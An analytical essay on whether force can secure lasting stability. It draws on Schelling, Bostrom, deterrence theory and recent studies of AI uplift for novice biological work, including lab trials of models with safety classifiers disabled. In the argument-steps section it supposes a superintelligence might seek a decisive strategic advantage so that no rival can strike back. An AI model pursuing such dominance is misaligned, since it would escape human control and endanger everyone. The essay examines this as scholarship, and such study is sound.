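# Is violence futile? Whether force can secure lasting stability, and how a superintelligence would judge it

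## What does the claim say?

The claim that violence is futile has a long history in ethics and politics, but discussions of advanced AI have given it a narrower form. On this view, modern weapons can destroy any place on Earth and no defence can reliably stop them, so armed force can no longer guarantee anyone's safety. A mind much more intelligent than ours would recognise this and regard human wars, and the arsenals that states keep for them, as pointless. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem put a version of the idea into fiction. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, holds a similar view. In an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he blamed human stupidity for the world's troubles and called a full hand-over to AI "our salvation".

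The first half of the argument comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence and the second from speculation about superintelligence. Both use ordinary words in special senses, so this section defines those words first.

### Force, coercion and threats

Force, in the broad sense, means physical violence against people or property and the readiness to use it. A policeman who knocks a man down uses force, and so does an army that shells a town. War is force on a large scale. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein counts as war any large, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal.

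In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished seizing a thing from frightening its owner into handing it over. The first is brute force, which takes or destroys something without the victim's cooperation. A bulldozer pushing through a line of parked cars uses brute force, as did the soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them.

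Coercion is getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm. A driver who edges into a busy junction is coercing the other drivers, because he expects them to give way rather than risk a crash. Soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave were also using coercion, whereas soldiers who hunted Comanches down to exterminate them were using brute force. Schelling points out that the suffering might have looked much the same in both campaigns, but the soldiers' aims were different.

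Brute force can accomplish only what requires no help from the victim. A policeman can disable a man with a blow, but to walk him to jail he needs the man to cooperate, so he uses a hold that hurts only while the man resists. Besides the ability to cause pain, coercion requires that the victim understand what the other side wants and believe that refusing will bring the harm and complying will avert it. Complying must also be less bad for him than the harm. Schelling adds that the power to hurt, unlike brute force, works best when held in reserve.

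Capacities to hurt do not cancel each other in the way that opposing strengths do. Two armies cannot both overrun each other, but two states can ruin each other's cities, and an enemy's grief does almost nothing to reduce one's own.

Coercion takes different forms depending on who has to make the next move. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling kept the usual word, deterrence, for a threat meant to stop someone from doing something they have not yet done. A motorist who parks across a lane deters other drivers from using it, and an army that lays a minefield deters an advance. In both cases, the one making the threat sets it up and then waits for the other side to move.

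Schelling coined the word "compellence" for the more active kind of threat, which is meant to make someone do something or undo what they have done. For example, a landlord turns off the water and electricity until a tenant leaves. In June 1945, when French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and the threat worked.

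Compellence needs a deadline, and the threatener must make clear how far the other side has to go and that the demands will end there. A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line, we shoot" can stand for decades without a deadline, and nothing visible happens while it works. That is convenient for the threatener, but it also means the threat has no natural end after which it can no longer fail.

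### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in nearly everything, from creative scientific work to dealing with others and what he called "general wisdom". Later writers still follow this definition closely. He left open what a superintelligence would run on and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which outperform any individual at some tasks but are not intellects and do badly at others, such as real-time conversation. The futility argument concerns superintelligent AI in particular, and requires it to be far better than people at strategy.

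Superintelligence is different from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use AGI for systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be well beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what such an intellect would want, so a reader who takes the word "wisdom" to mean that it would be peaceable is adding to the definition.

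A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Bostrom brought the term into use in a later book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale identifies the early Cold War as the closest historical analogue, when the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them but the Soviet Union did not. Both governments knew the gap would close, and some senior American officers argued for attacking before it did.

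Domination is a demanding standard. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient now, and that dominating everyone may be much harder than destroying them. The dominant party may also have to be safe from every existing and future attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a state's decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could achieve this, since the leading state would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level.

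Both coercion and brute force could turn such a lead into dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a state that uses its lead to stop every other AI programme, by threat or by military action, and so makes its position permanent. Rendall and colleagues use the terms of international relations to describe the change: the world would pass from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

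Writers disagree about whether the definition should include willingness to use the lead. Bostrom defined it by ability alone, while Pimpale includes willingness, reasoning that a method its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. Bostrom's definition seems better for the futility argument, because the argument needs one step for what a superintelligence understands and another for what it chooses to do.

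### Three meanings of "futile"

Somebody who calls a war futile may mean that it was wasteful, because some settlement would have left both sides better off. Goldstein explains this with a standard model in which two parties dispute a pot of resources. They can fight, which gives each a chance at the whole pot minus the cost of war, or strike a bargain that gives each a guaranteed share and destroys nothing. Suppose the pot is worth 100, the two sides are equally likely to win, and war would cost each of them 10. Each can then expect 40 from fighting, so both do better under any split that gives each more than 40. This argument requires war to be costly for both parties. Goldstein notes that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power becomes extreme, and that such models do not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

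"Futile" can also mean that force is ineffective and does not achieve its aim. In Schelling's account of the French war in Algeria, the French army kept trying to make the war a contest of strength, but it could not protect people from nationalists who lived among them. It eventually turned to inflicting pain, and that failed too. In the American campaign against Mexico in 1847, force achieved its aim. The United States captured the capital and traded it for everything it wanted from the war.

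"Futile" can also mean that force works now but cannot guarantee safety for ever. A state that deters every attack for fifty years may still be vulnerable in the fifty-first.

The First World War was futile in some of these senses but not in others. Schelling remarks that it could have stopped at any time after the Battle of the Marne, which was over by mid-September 1914. The governments had plenty of time to count the dead and discuss terms, but they fought on for four more years, which was wasteful if any fighting is. The fighting was effective for the Allies, who needed to defeat the German army and did. But their victory was insecure, since Britain and France were at war with Germany again twenty-one years after the armistice.

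The argument about superintelligence depends on "futile" meaning that force cannot keep anybody safe indefinitely. The successful campaign to capture Mexico City in 1847 has little bearing on that claim, but a reader who takes "futile" to mean "ineffective" will think it plainly refutes the argument.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has eight steps:

1. Weapons can reach and destroy people anywhere.
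2. No defence can reliably stop them.
3. Security therefore rests on threats: each side holds back because it fears what would follow an attack.
4. Threats sometimes fail.
5. Over a long enough time, at least one failure is nearly certain.
6. Force therefore cannot guarantee long-run stability.
7. A superintelligence would see this.
8. It would act on what it sees.

The premises about reach and defence are empirical, so a new weapon or defence could change whether they are true. Schelling reported both as common claims in his day, but he thought the usual version was wrong about what was new. The United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan in 1945 without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. Nuclear weapons changed the speed and order of events. In earlier wars between roughly equal powers, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it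 could do its worst to the people behind it, so victory protected the victor's homeland. A nuclear state can devastate an enemy it has not beaten, and it can suffer the same while it is winning.

The next step in the argument is that if neither side can block an attack, each can still try to deter the other with threats. This step is partly an inference from the previous two and partly a further empirical claim, because it assumes that nothing else, such as trade or a common government, is keeping people safe.

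The claim that threats sometimes fail is also empirical, and the conditions for coercion suggest how they could fail. The other side may misunderstand or disbelieve the threat, or it may expect an attack whatever it does and so see nothing to gain by holding back. The party making the threat can also be a source of danger. Schelling, discussing President Kennedy's speech at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, thought that even a responsible government would find it hard to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance. We need historical evidence to judge how often threats have failed and how much of the peace since 1945 nuclear deterrence explains.

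The step from "sometimes" to "nearly certain" is mathematical, but it depends on an empirical number, the annual risk. This is the probability that deterrence fails in a given year if it has not failed before. If that risk is a constant p, the chance of getting through n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The arithmetic is certain, but people can dispute the empirical assumption that the risk stays constant, or at least above some fixed positive level. Step 6 only draws the conclusion from the earlier steps.

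Step 7 is a prediction about what a very capable mind would believe. It could be tested in principle, but nobody has a superintelligence to examine. Rendall and colleagues report a related view, that AGI might be less prone to the cognitive limits and emotions that distort human decisions, and so might reduce the number of wars that begin in misperception. Someone could accept that view and still doubt the prediction in step 7 that the system would reach one particular conclusion about force in general.

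Step 8 concerns motives and is a separate claim from step 7. Goldstein treats having goals that conflict with ours and being able to reason strategically as two different features of the AI systems that interest him. A system could understand why deterrence fails in the long run and not care, or care more about something else. The American atomic monopoly offers a human parallel. President Eisenhower and the officers who wanted a preventive war could all see that the chance to strike was passing, but Eisenhower, by Pimpale's account, balked at the number of dead.

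The phrase "act on what it sees" is also ambiguous. A mind convinced that force cannot guarantee safety while rivals can strike back might give up force, or it might seek a decisive strategic advantage so that no rival can strike back. Steps 1 to 7 are compatible with either choice, but the claim that a superintelligence would regard violence as futile requires it to give up force.

The conclusion about force in step 6 is also weaker than the slogan, because something that cannot guarantee a result can still make it more likely. People lock their doors even though a lock cannot guarantee that no burglar will get in. To show that force is useless, the argument would need a further premise, either that force does nothing to lower the risk of attack or that something else lowers it further without unacceptable drawbacks. Without that premise, a government could accept every step through the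 sixth and keep funding an army because it expects the army to keep the country safer over the next thirty years than any alternative would.

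## Why would weapons stop protecting people once destruction can reach anywhere?

The first two steps of the futility argument depend on long-range weapons, which can hurt people whose army is still undefeated. The spread of such power to small groups would be a separate problem, because a government can threaten to retaliate against another state but may have no way to threaten a group it cannot find.

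### Bloch and Angell on the profits of war

People doubted the usefulness of war well before anyone could destroy a city from another continent. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway financier, argued in *The Future of War* (1898) that magazine rifles, smokeless powder and modern artillery had made attacks across open ground ruinous. He expected armies to dig in and fight without a decisive result until hunger and bankruptcy at home ended the war. Much of this proved true on the Western Front. But Bloch thought attack was futile because defence had become so strong. His entrenched armies would still have protected the people behind them, whereas the argument about superintelligence depends on defence being weak.

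The English journalist Norman Angell argued instead, in *The Great Illusion* (1910), that conquest does not pay. Modern wealth consists largely of credit and trade, so a conqueror who plunders a foreign banking system destroys much of the wealth he came for and damages his own banks as well. If he leaves property with its owners, he gains little beyond the cost of governing them. Angell pointed out that investors paid more for the bonds of Belgium, which could not have defended itself against a great power, than for those of Germany. He thought governments might well fight anyway for as long as they believed conquest was profitable, although he is often remembered for announcing, shortly before 1914, that war had become impossible.

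The political scientist Peter Liberman tested Angell's claim in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) by looking at what conquerors had extracted from industrial societies, including those in Nazi-occupied western Europe, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. Conquerors who were ruthless enough could extract a great deal, because most people complied once resistance looked hopeless. Modern economies also produced a larger surplus to take, and modern communications helped the occupiers police the population. The claim therefore holds best for conquerors unwilling to be brutal.

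In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom notes that some scholars of international relations still believe the gains from conquest have fallen since the industrial age, and that this has helped keep the peace. He adds that new technology could make land and raw materials more valuable again. Even if conquest is unprofitable, that only makes war wasteful, and a war that leaves the aggressor worse off can still kill the people he attacks.

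### Strength and distance

In his 1957 article "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State", the political scientist John Herz argued that states had won people's allegiance because they could protect them. Gunpowder had made castles and walled towns unsafe, and larger territories with fortified frontiers had replaced them. Herz called this protection a hard shell. Blockade and propaganda had already begun to penetrate it, bombers could fly over it, and nuclear weapons removed it entirely. He expected the territorial state to decline as a result.

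Herz retracted part of this argument in 1968, in "The Territorial State Revisited". Decolonisation had created dozens of new states, nationalism was as strong as ever, and borders mattered more than he had expected because the nuclear powers were reluctant to use their weapons. He still thought states were physically exposed, but he had been wrong to suppose that a state which cannot block an attack must soon lose its place in politics.

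Kenneth Boulding, a British-born economist, gave the idea of a protective shell a simple mathematical form in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). In his model, a state with strength S at home can bring S − cd to bear at distance d, where c is the strength it loses per unit of distance. Boulding called a state unconditionally viable if no rival can outmatch it on its own territory. A state that fails this test can survive only if stronger rivals choose to leave it alone.

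Suppose two states have strengths of 10 and 8 and lie 6 units apart. The table shows how much strength each would have left on reaching the other's home, at different rates of loss.

| Loss per unit of distance | Stronger state arrives with (needs more than 8) | Weaker state arrives with (needs more than 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose a state with a strength of 10 attacks a state with a strength of 8 that is 6 units of distance away. If the attacker loses 1 point of strength per unit, it arrives with 4 and the weaker state is safe. If railways or aircraft cut the loss to 0.2, it arrives with 8.8 and the weaker state is no longer safe. The threshold is a loss of one third per unit, at which the attacker arrives with exactly 8. In general, the weaker state is secure only if the attacker loses more strength over the distance than its initial advantage.

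The numbers are arbitrary and real forces don't lose strength in a straight line, but the model shows how better transport can remove a country's security even if nobody's arsenal grows. It gives the futility argument only limited support, though, because the stronger state is safe in every row of the table. Even when distance doesn't weaken its forces, the weaker state arrives with 8 against 10. If Boulding's model were complete, longer reach would endanger small countries, but a large enough power could still protect its people by staying stronger than its rivals.

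Nuclear weapons remove that exception. The model assumes that in an attack the side with less strength is beaten and achieves nothing. That is true of brute force, where, as Schelling wrote, how much strength is "enough" depends on what the opponent has. But a state can now hurt its opponent without first defeating the defending army, so the model doesn't fit the power to hurt. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), agrees with Schelling that this change matters more than the size of the explosions. On this account, the larger state in Boulding's example has no more of a shell than the smaller one.

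Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. In the pre-nuclear world, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power without an ally. With nuclear weapons, it is fairly secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. The weapons protect the regime through the threat of retaliation. If its enemies bombed North Korea anyway, the warheads could not shield anyone living there.

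Boulding's gradient, the rate at which military strength declines with distance, has flattened much more for destroying a country than for occupying one. A missile loses almost none of its destructive power by crossing an ocean, but an occupying army still needs ships, fuel and somewhere to land, and a defender can attack all of them.

Once both sides can punish, every state's survival is conditional in Boulding's sense, and he argued that a peace resting on deterrence must eventually fail. In a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell similarly said that making war rare would not be enough and that great wars had to be abolished. Russell was thinking of wars between governments, which can at least be located and have something to lose.

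### When the attacker need not be a state

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot un-invent it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

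Bostrom uses that phrase to describe the world roughly as it is. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something highly illegal, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most care a lot about money, status or comfort, but a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

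A nuclear bomb requires material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his main illustration, Bostrom asks what would have followed if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a bomb from common household materials. Secrecy would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, some from hatred and some, he suggests, just to see what would happen.

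The threshold depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it can do. Suppose a five-person team with moderate skills needed a year to make one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend that year producing a disease that could kill billions from a single release anywhere, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. His hypothesis also covers technologies that reward states for striking first, but the spread of destructive technology is a harder problem for deterrence.

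Deterrence works only if the defender can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. Identification may be difficult after a biological attack. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American panel, has warned that the United States is not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next one, and that AI might help design agents that existing methods can't trace. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught, because members of the apocalyptic residual accept that in advance.

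The danger grows as more groups gain this power. Suppose each of nine nuclear states has a 0.1% chance of launching an attack in a given year. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%. Now suppose ten thousand groups have comparable power, and each is ten times less likely to attack, with a 0.01% chance a year. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring the risk back down to 0.9%, each group would have to become about 110 times less likely to attack.

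These inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each actor decides independently. Real groups copy one another and respond to the same events, so attacks would probably come in clusters. If each actor's risk stayed the same, clustering would usually mean more years with no attack and some years with many. The damage from each attack also matters, since a world can survive local failures. But under any plausible adjustment, ten thousand armed groups would still be harder to deter than nine governments.

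Persuasion would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a weapon that does not exist yet, and his uncertainty is spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual reduces it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. The chance that this prevents the devastation is therefore about 10% if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and about 5% if it covers six.

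Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, as people had been warning. He also worried about basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. His demand for data seems a fair check on claims that the world is already growing more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because a trend in past attacks might be a poor guide to a technology that suddenly made mass killing easy.

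### Is AI spreading the means of mass destruction?

Fearon guesses that if artificial general intelligence arrives, its most worrying effect on national security will be to give individuals and small groups better access to weapons of mass destruction. He is slightly less concerned about states, since they can deter one another and have to worry about infecting their own populations. But if people everywhere could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, he thinks more than one of the world's eight billion would try. He suggests that one important obstacle for such groups so far has been the difficulty of producing and delivering an agent on a large scale, even for those who know how to make it.

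Whether present AI systems lower that barrier depends a good deal on where researchers test them. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices written and computer-based problems. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" means how much a tool improves someone's performance.) That is a large effect, but answering questions about biology is quite different from doing laboratory work.

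*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Earlier laboratory trials had at most ten participants. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers switched off.

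AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered success, to 2.62. The AI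 group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Better models can remove that barrier, even if some of the failures came from a lack of tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people pick up only by doing it. The analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the accuracy of such advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not count on inexperience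 to protect them. Beginners may still fail at the bench with better advice, so neither paper replaces a new trial.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small exercise in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of people who did no laboratory work, one of them a significant outlier. The company was at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

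Organised groups, laboratory insiders and states may also need closer watching than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes lone actors, who gain information but still have to carry out the physical work, from organised groups that can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at laboratories can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain least in relative terms because they start with so much, but a small improvement by a state could matter more. In October 2026 the Singapore newspaper Zaobao reported in *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI makes biological weapons easier to develop") that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of misuse that might have supported weapons research, all by scientists outside the United States. The experts it cited thought that ordinary people still could not easily make such weapons, because they lacked the skill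 and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials.

The evidence does not support using a figure like ten thousand capable groups in the earlier calculation. It does suggest that the number of capable groups depends partly on the quality of the available advice, and that this advice is improving. Nobody has a good estimate of how many groups have both the ability and the motive.

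### Can defence catch up?

The same technology can help defenders, so its spread doesn't by itself show that attackers will win. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more, the extra investment favours attack at first and defence later in several kinds of conflict. For example, a small army cannot cover a long frontier, so an invader benefits when both armies grow from tiny to small. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the frontier, further growth on both sides tends to help the defender.

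Software gives a cleaner example. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. The defender repairs whatever he finds, so the attacker needs a flaw that he has found and the defender has missed. For each flaw the chance of that is p(1 − p). If both sides have weak tools and p is 10%, the attacker has about a 61% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. At 50% his chance rises to 94%. At 99% it falls to about 10%, because the defender has closed nearly everything. (The numbers are invented, and the two searches are independent.)

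So a period in which AI helps attackers need not last. But the advantage shifts back only if defenders can find and close the gaps, and they may not always be able to. Software companies can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine takes time to develop and then has to reach people one by one. Fearon says we would have to hope that AI is also very good at designing vaccines and antidotes. He is more optimistic about conventional war between states, where he guesses that better surveillance and targeting would favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross open ground.

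If the balance depends on which tools arrive first, people can try to influence the order. Bostrom calls slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones differential technological development. He would discourage work that makes nuclear material cheaper to produce and encourage better detection of disease outbreaks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for a similar programme that he calls defensive accelerationism, which puts more weight on speeding up defence.

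The United Kingdom has a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The same article reports RAND's view that no single safeguard will be enough and that governments need several layers, including limits on access and screening of materials. The United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

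Such measures could make defence more effective than it is today. Bostrom supports them but does not think they are a general solution. They give people more time, which helps if a good defence is coming. For some technologies there may never be one, because destruction may keep its advantage over defence however far science advances.

### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom finds the other options too weak and concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance. States would have to be able to stop any individual or small group from committing mass destruction, including people whom no punishment deters. Some institution would also have to be able to settle the most dangerous disputes between states and make sure that every state polices its own territory. Where a single release could kill billions, one country that refused to do this policing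 on privacy grounds would endanger everyone else.

To show how far this might go, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its economic output. He thinks that if a few great cities were lost in his household-bomb scenario, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

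Bostrom leaves open whether governments should build this, and he lists serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. The system could also provoke some of the hatred it was meant to contain. But he doubts that governments could safely wait until the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system takes years to build and they might get only days or hours of warning. He suggests they might build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused, though he admits this would also make oppression more likely.

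The futility argument is that people should move towards giving up force because weapons fail to protect them. Bostrom starts from much the same failure but makes a case for more coercion, with police who can intercept anyone and an authority that can overrule any state. Under his hypothesis, that authority need not be a world government. One superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

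## Do threats and force get states what they want?

Deterrence theorists accept that no defence can reliably stop nuclear weapons but deny that this leaves everybody unsafe. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars and would now have to exist mainly to avert them. A government that cannot block an attack may still prevent one if the attacker knows that enough of the government's weapons would survive to ruin his own country.

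### How many weapons must survive?

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have it, each can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

Deterring an attack may take surprisingly few nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has N warheads, a surprise attack destroys a fraction q of them, and a fraction r of the survivors reach their targets and ruin one city each. The attacker should then expect to lose N(1 − q)r cities. If the attacker values what it hopes to gain at no more than L cities, attacking is irrational when N(1 − q)r is greater than L.

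Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and an attacker would accept losing one city but no more. If the attacker destroys 95 of the warheads and four-fifths of the rest get through, the attacker loses four cities. To bring its expected loss below one city, it would have to destroy 99. Against 400 warheads, it would have to destroy 399.

The same expected loss can carry different risks, though. Suppose the same 100 warheads are on five submarines, 20 to a boat, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. His expected loss is still four cities, but he now has about a 77% chance of sinking all five boats and losing nothing, and a 23% chance of losing 16 cities or more. A reckless leader might prefer those odds to the certain loss of four.

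A counterforce attack targets the other side's weapons so that it cannot retaliate. Submarines matter so much to deterrence because they are hard to find, which makes such an attack difficult.

Beyond a certain point, extra warheads add little to the damage. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, gives estimates that their department used in the 1960s. Delivering 400 one-megaton warheads would have killed about 30% of the Soviet population and destroyed 76% of Soviet industry. Delivering 800 would have raised those figures to 39% and 77%.

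In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when both sides have second-strike forces, which can retaliate after a nuclear attack, a lead in warheads protects neither from ruin. He therefore expected the superpowers to stay at peace and have few direct crises. He also expected the exact nuclear balance to have little effect on politics, because a state that can already be destroyed has little reason to care whether its enemy has 2,000 warheads or 3,000.

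Governments have not acted as though they believed that last claim. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes recent research showing that states constantly try to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and to make their rivals' forces less likely to survive an attack. Jervis thought such efforts were illogical. But second-strike capability may be less permanent than he supposed, and better sensors, including ones that use AI, could take it away.

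### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government's threat to retaliate after losing its cities is easy to believe, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a small island or an ally's province is much less credible, because the government would probably be destroying itself.

Schelling offered a way round this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Instead of threatening to start a war on purpose, a government can do something that might start one by accident or misjudgement, such as sending ships close to the enemy's. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In *Arms and Influence* he compared it to two mountaineers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving to where the ground is slippery.

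Suppose each side counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, and the island is worth 5 to the challenger and 20 to the defender. The challenger would never choose a certain war to gain the island, but he might accept up to a 0.5% risk of one, because 0.5% of 1,000 is 5. The defender would accept up to 2%. If they both know this, the challenger should give way once the risk passes 0.5%, and the defender, who values the island more, keeps it.

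In practice, neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own tolerance. Both may then keep raising the risk because each believes the other is about to stop. This tactic works only because the danger is real, so the accumulated risk will eventually become a concern for a government that uses it often.

### Caution and accidents

Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist of international relations, argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons make governments careful. Leaders who have only conventional weapons can convince themselves that a war will be short and victorious, but a leader who faces nuclear retaliation can see without careful calculation that he might lose everything. The possibility of retaliation is enough to deter him, even if he isn't sure it would happen. Waltz concluded that small arsenals are enough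 for deterrence, and that their gradual spread to more countries might do more good than harm.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objected that the large organisations that look after nuclear weapons don't always do what a sensible leader would want. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched American military records to see whether good management had prevented nuclear accidents or whether such complicated systems kept producing them anyway. He found many more close calls than he had expected.

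On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm had been wired wrongly and sounded the signal for pilots to take off. Interceptors carrying nuclear weapons were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them. The next day the Air Force launched a test missile from California as scheduled, although other missiles at the same base now had nuclear warheads.

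Sagan also doubted that armed forces would build arsenals able to survive an attack without outside pressure. In the 1950s the US Air Force kept its bombers on bases that a surprise attack could have wiped out, until civilian analysts objected, and much of the Navy was unenthusiastic about missile submarines.

Waltz replied that none of these accidents had caused a war. That is true, and Kennedy and Khrushchev were very cautious by the end of the crisis, but leaders' caution could not fix the faulty wiring at Volk Field. Nuclear weapons could make deliberate war less likely, as Waltz thought, and still add a risk of accidental war. His argument is more convincing about leaders' decisions than about what happens further down the chain of command.

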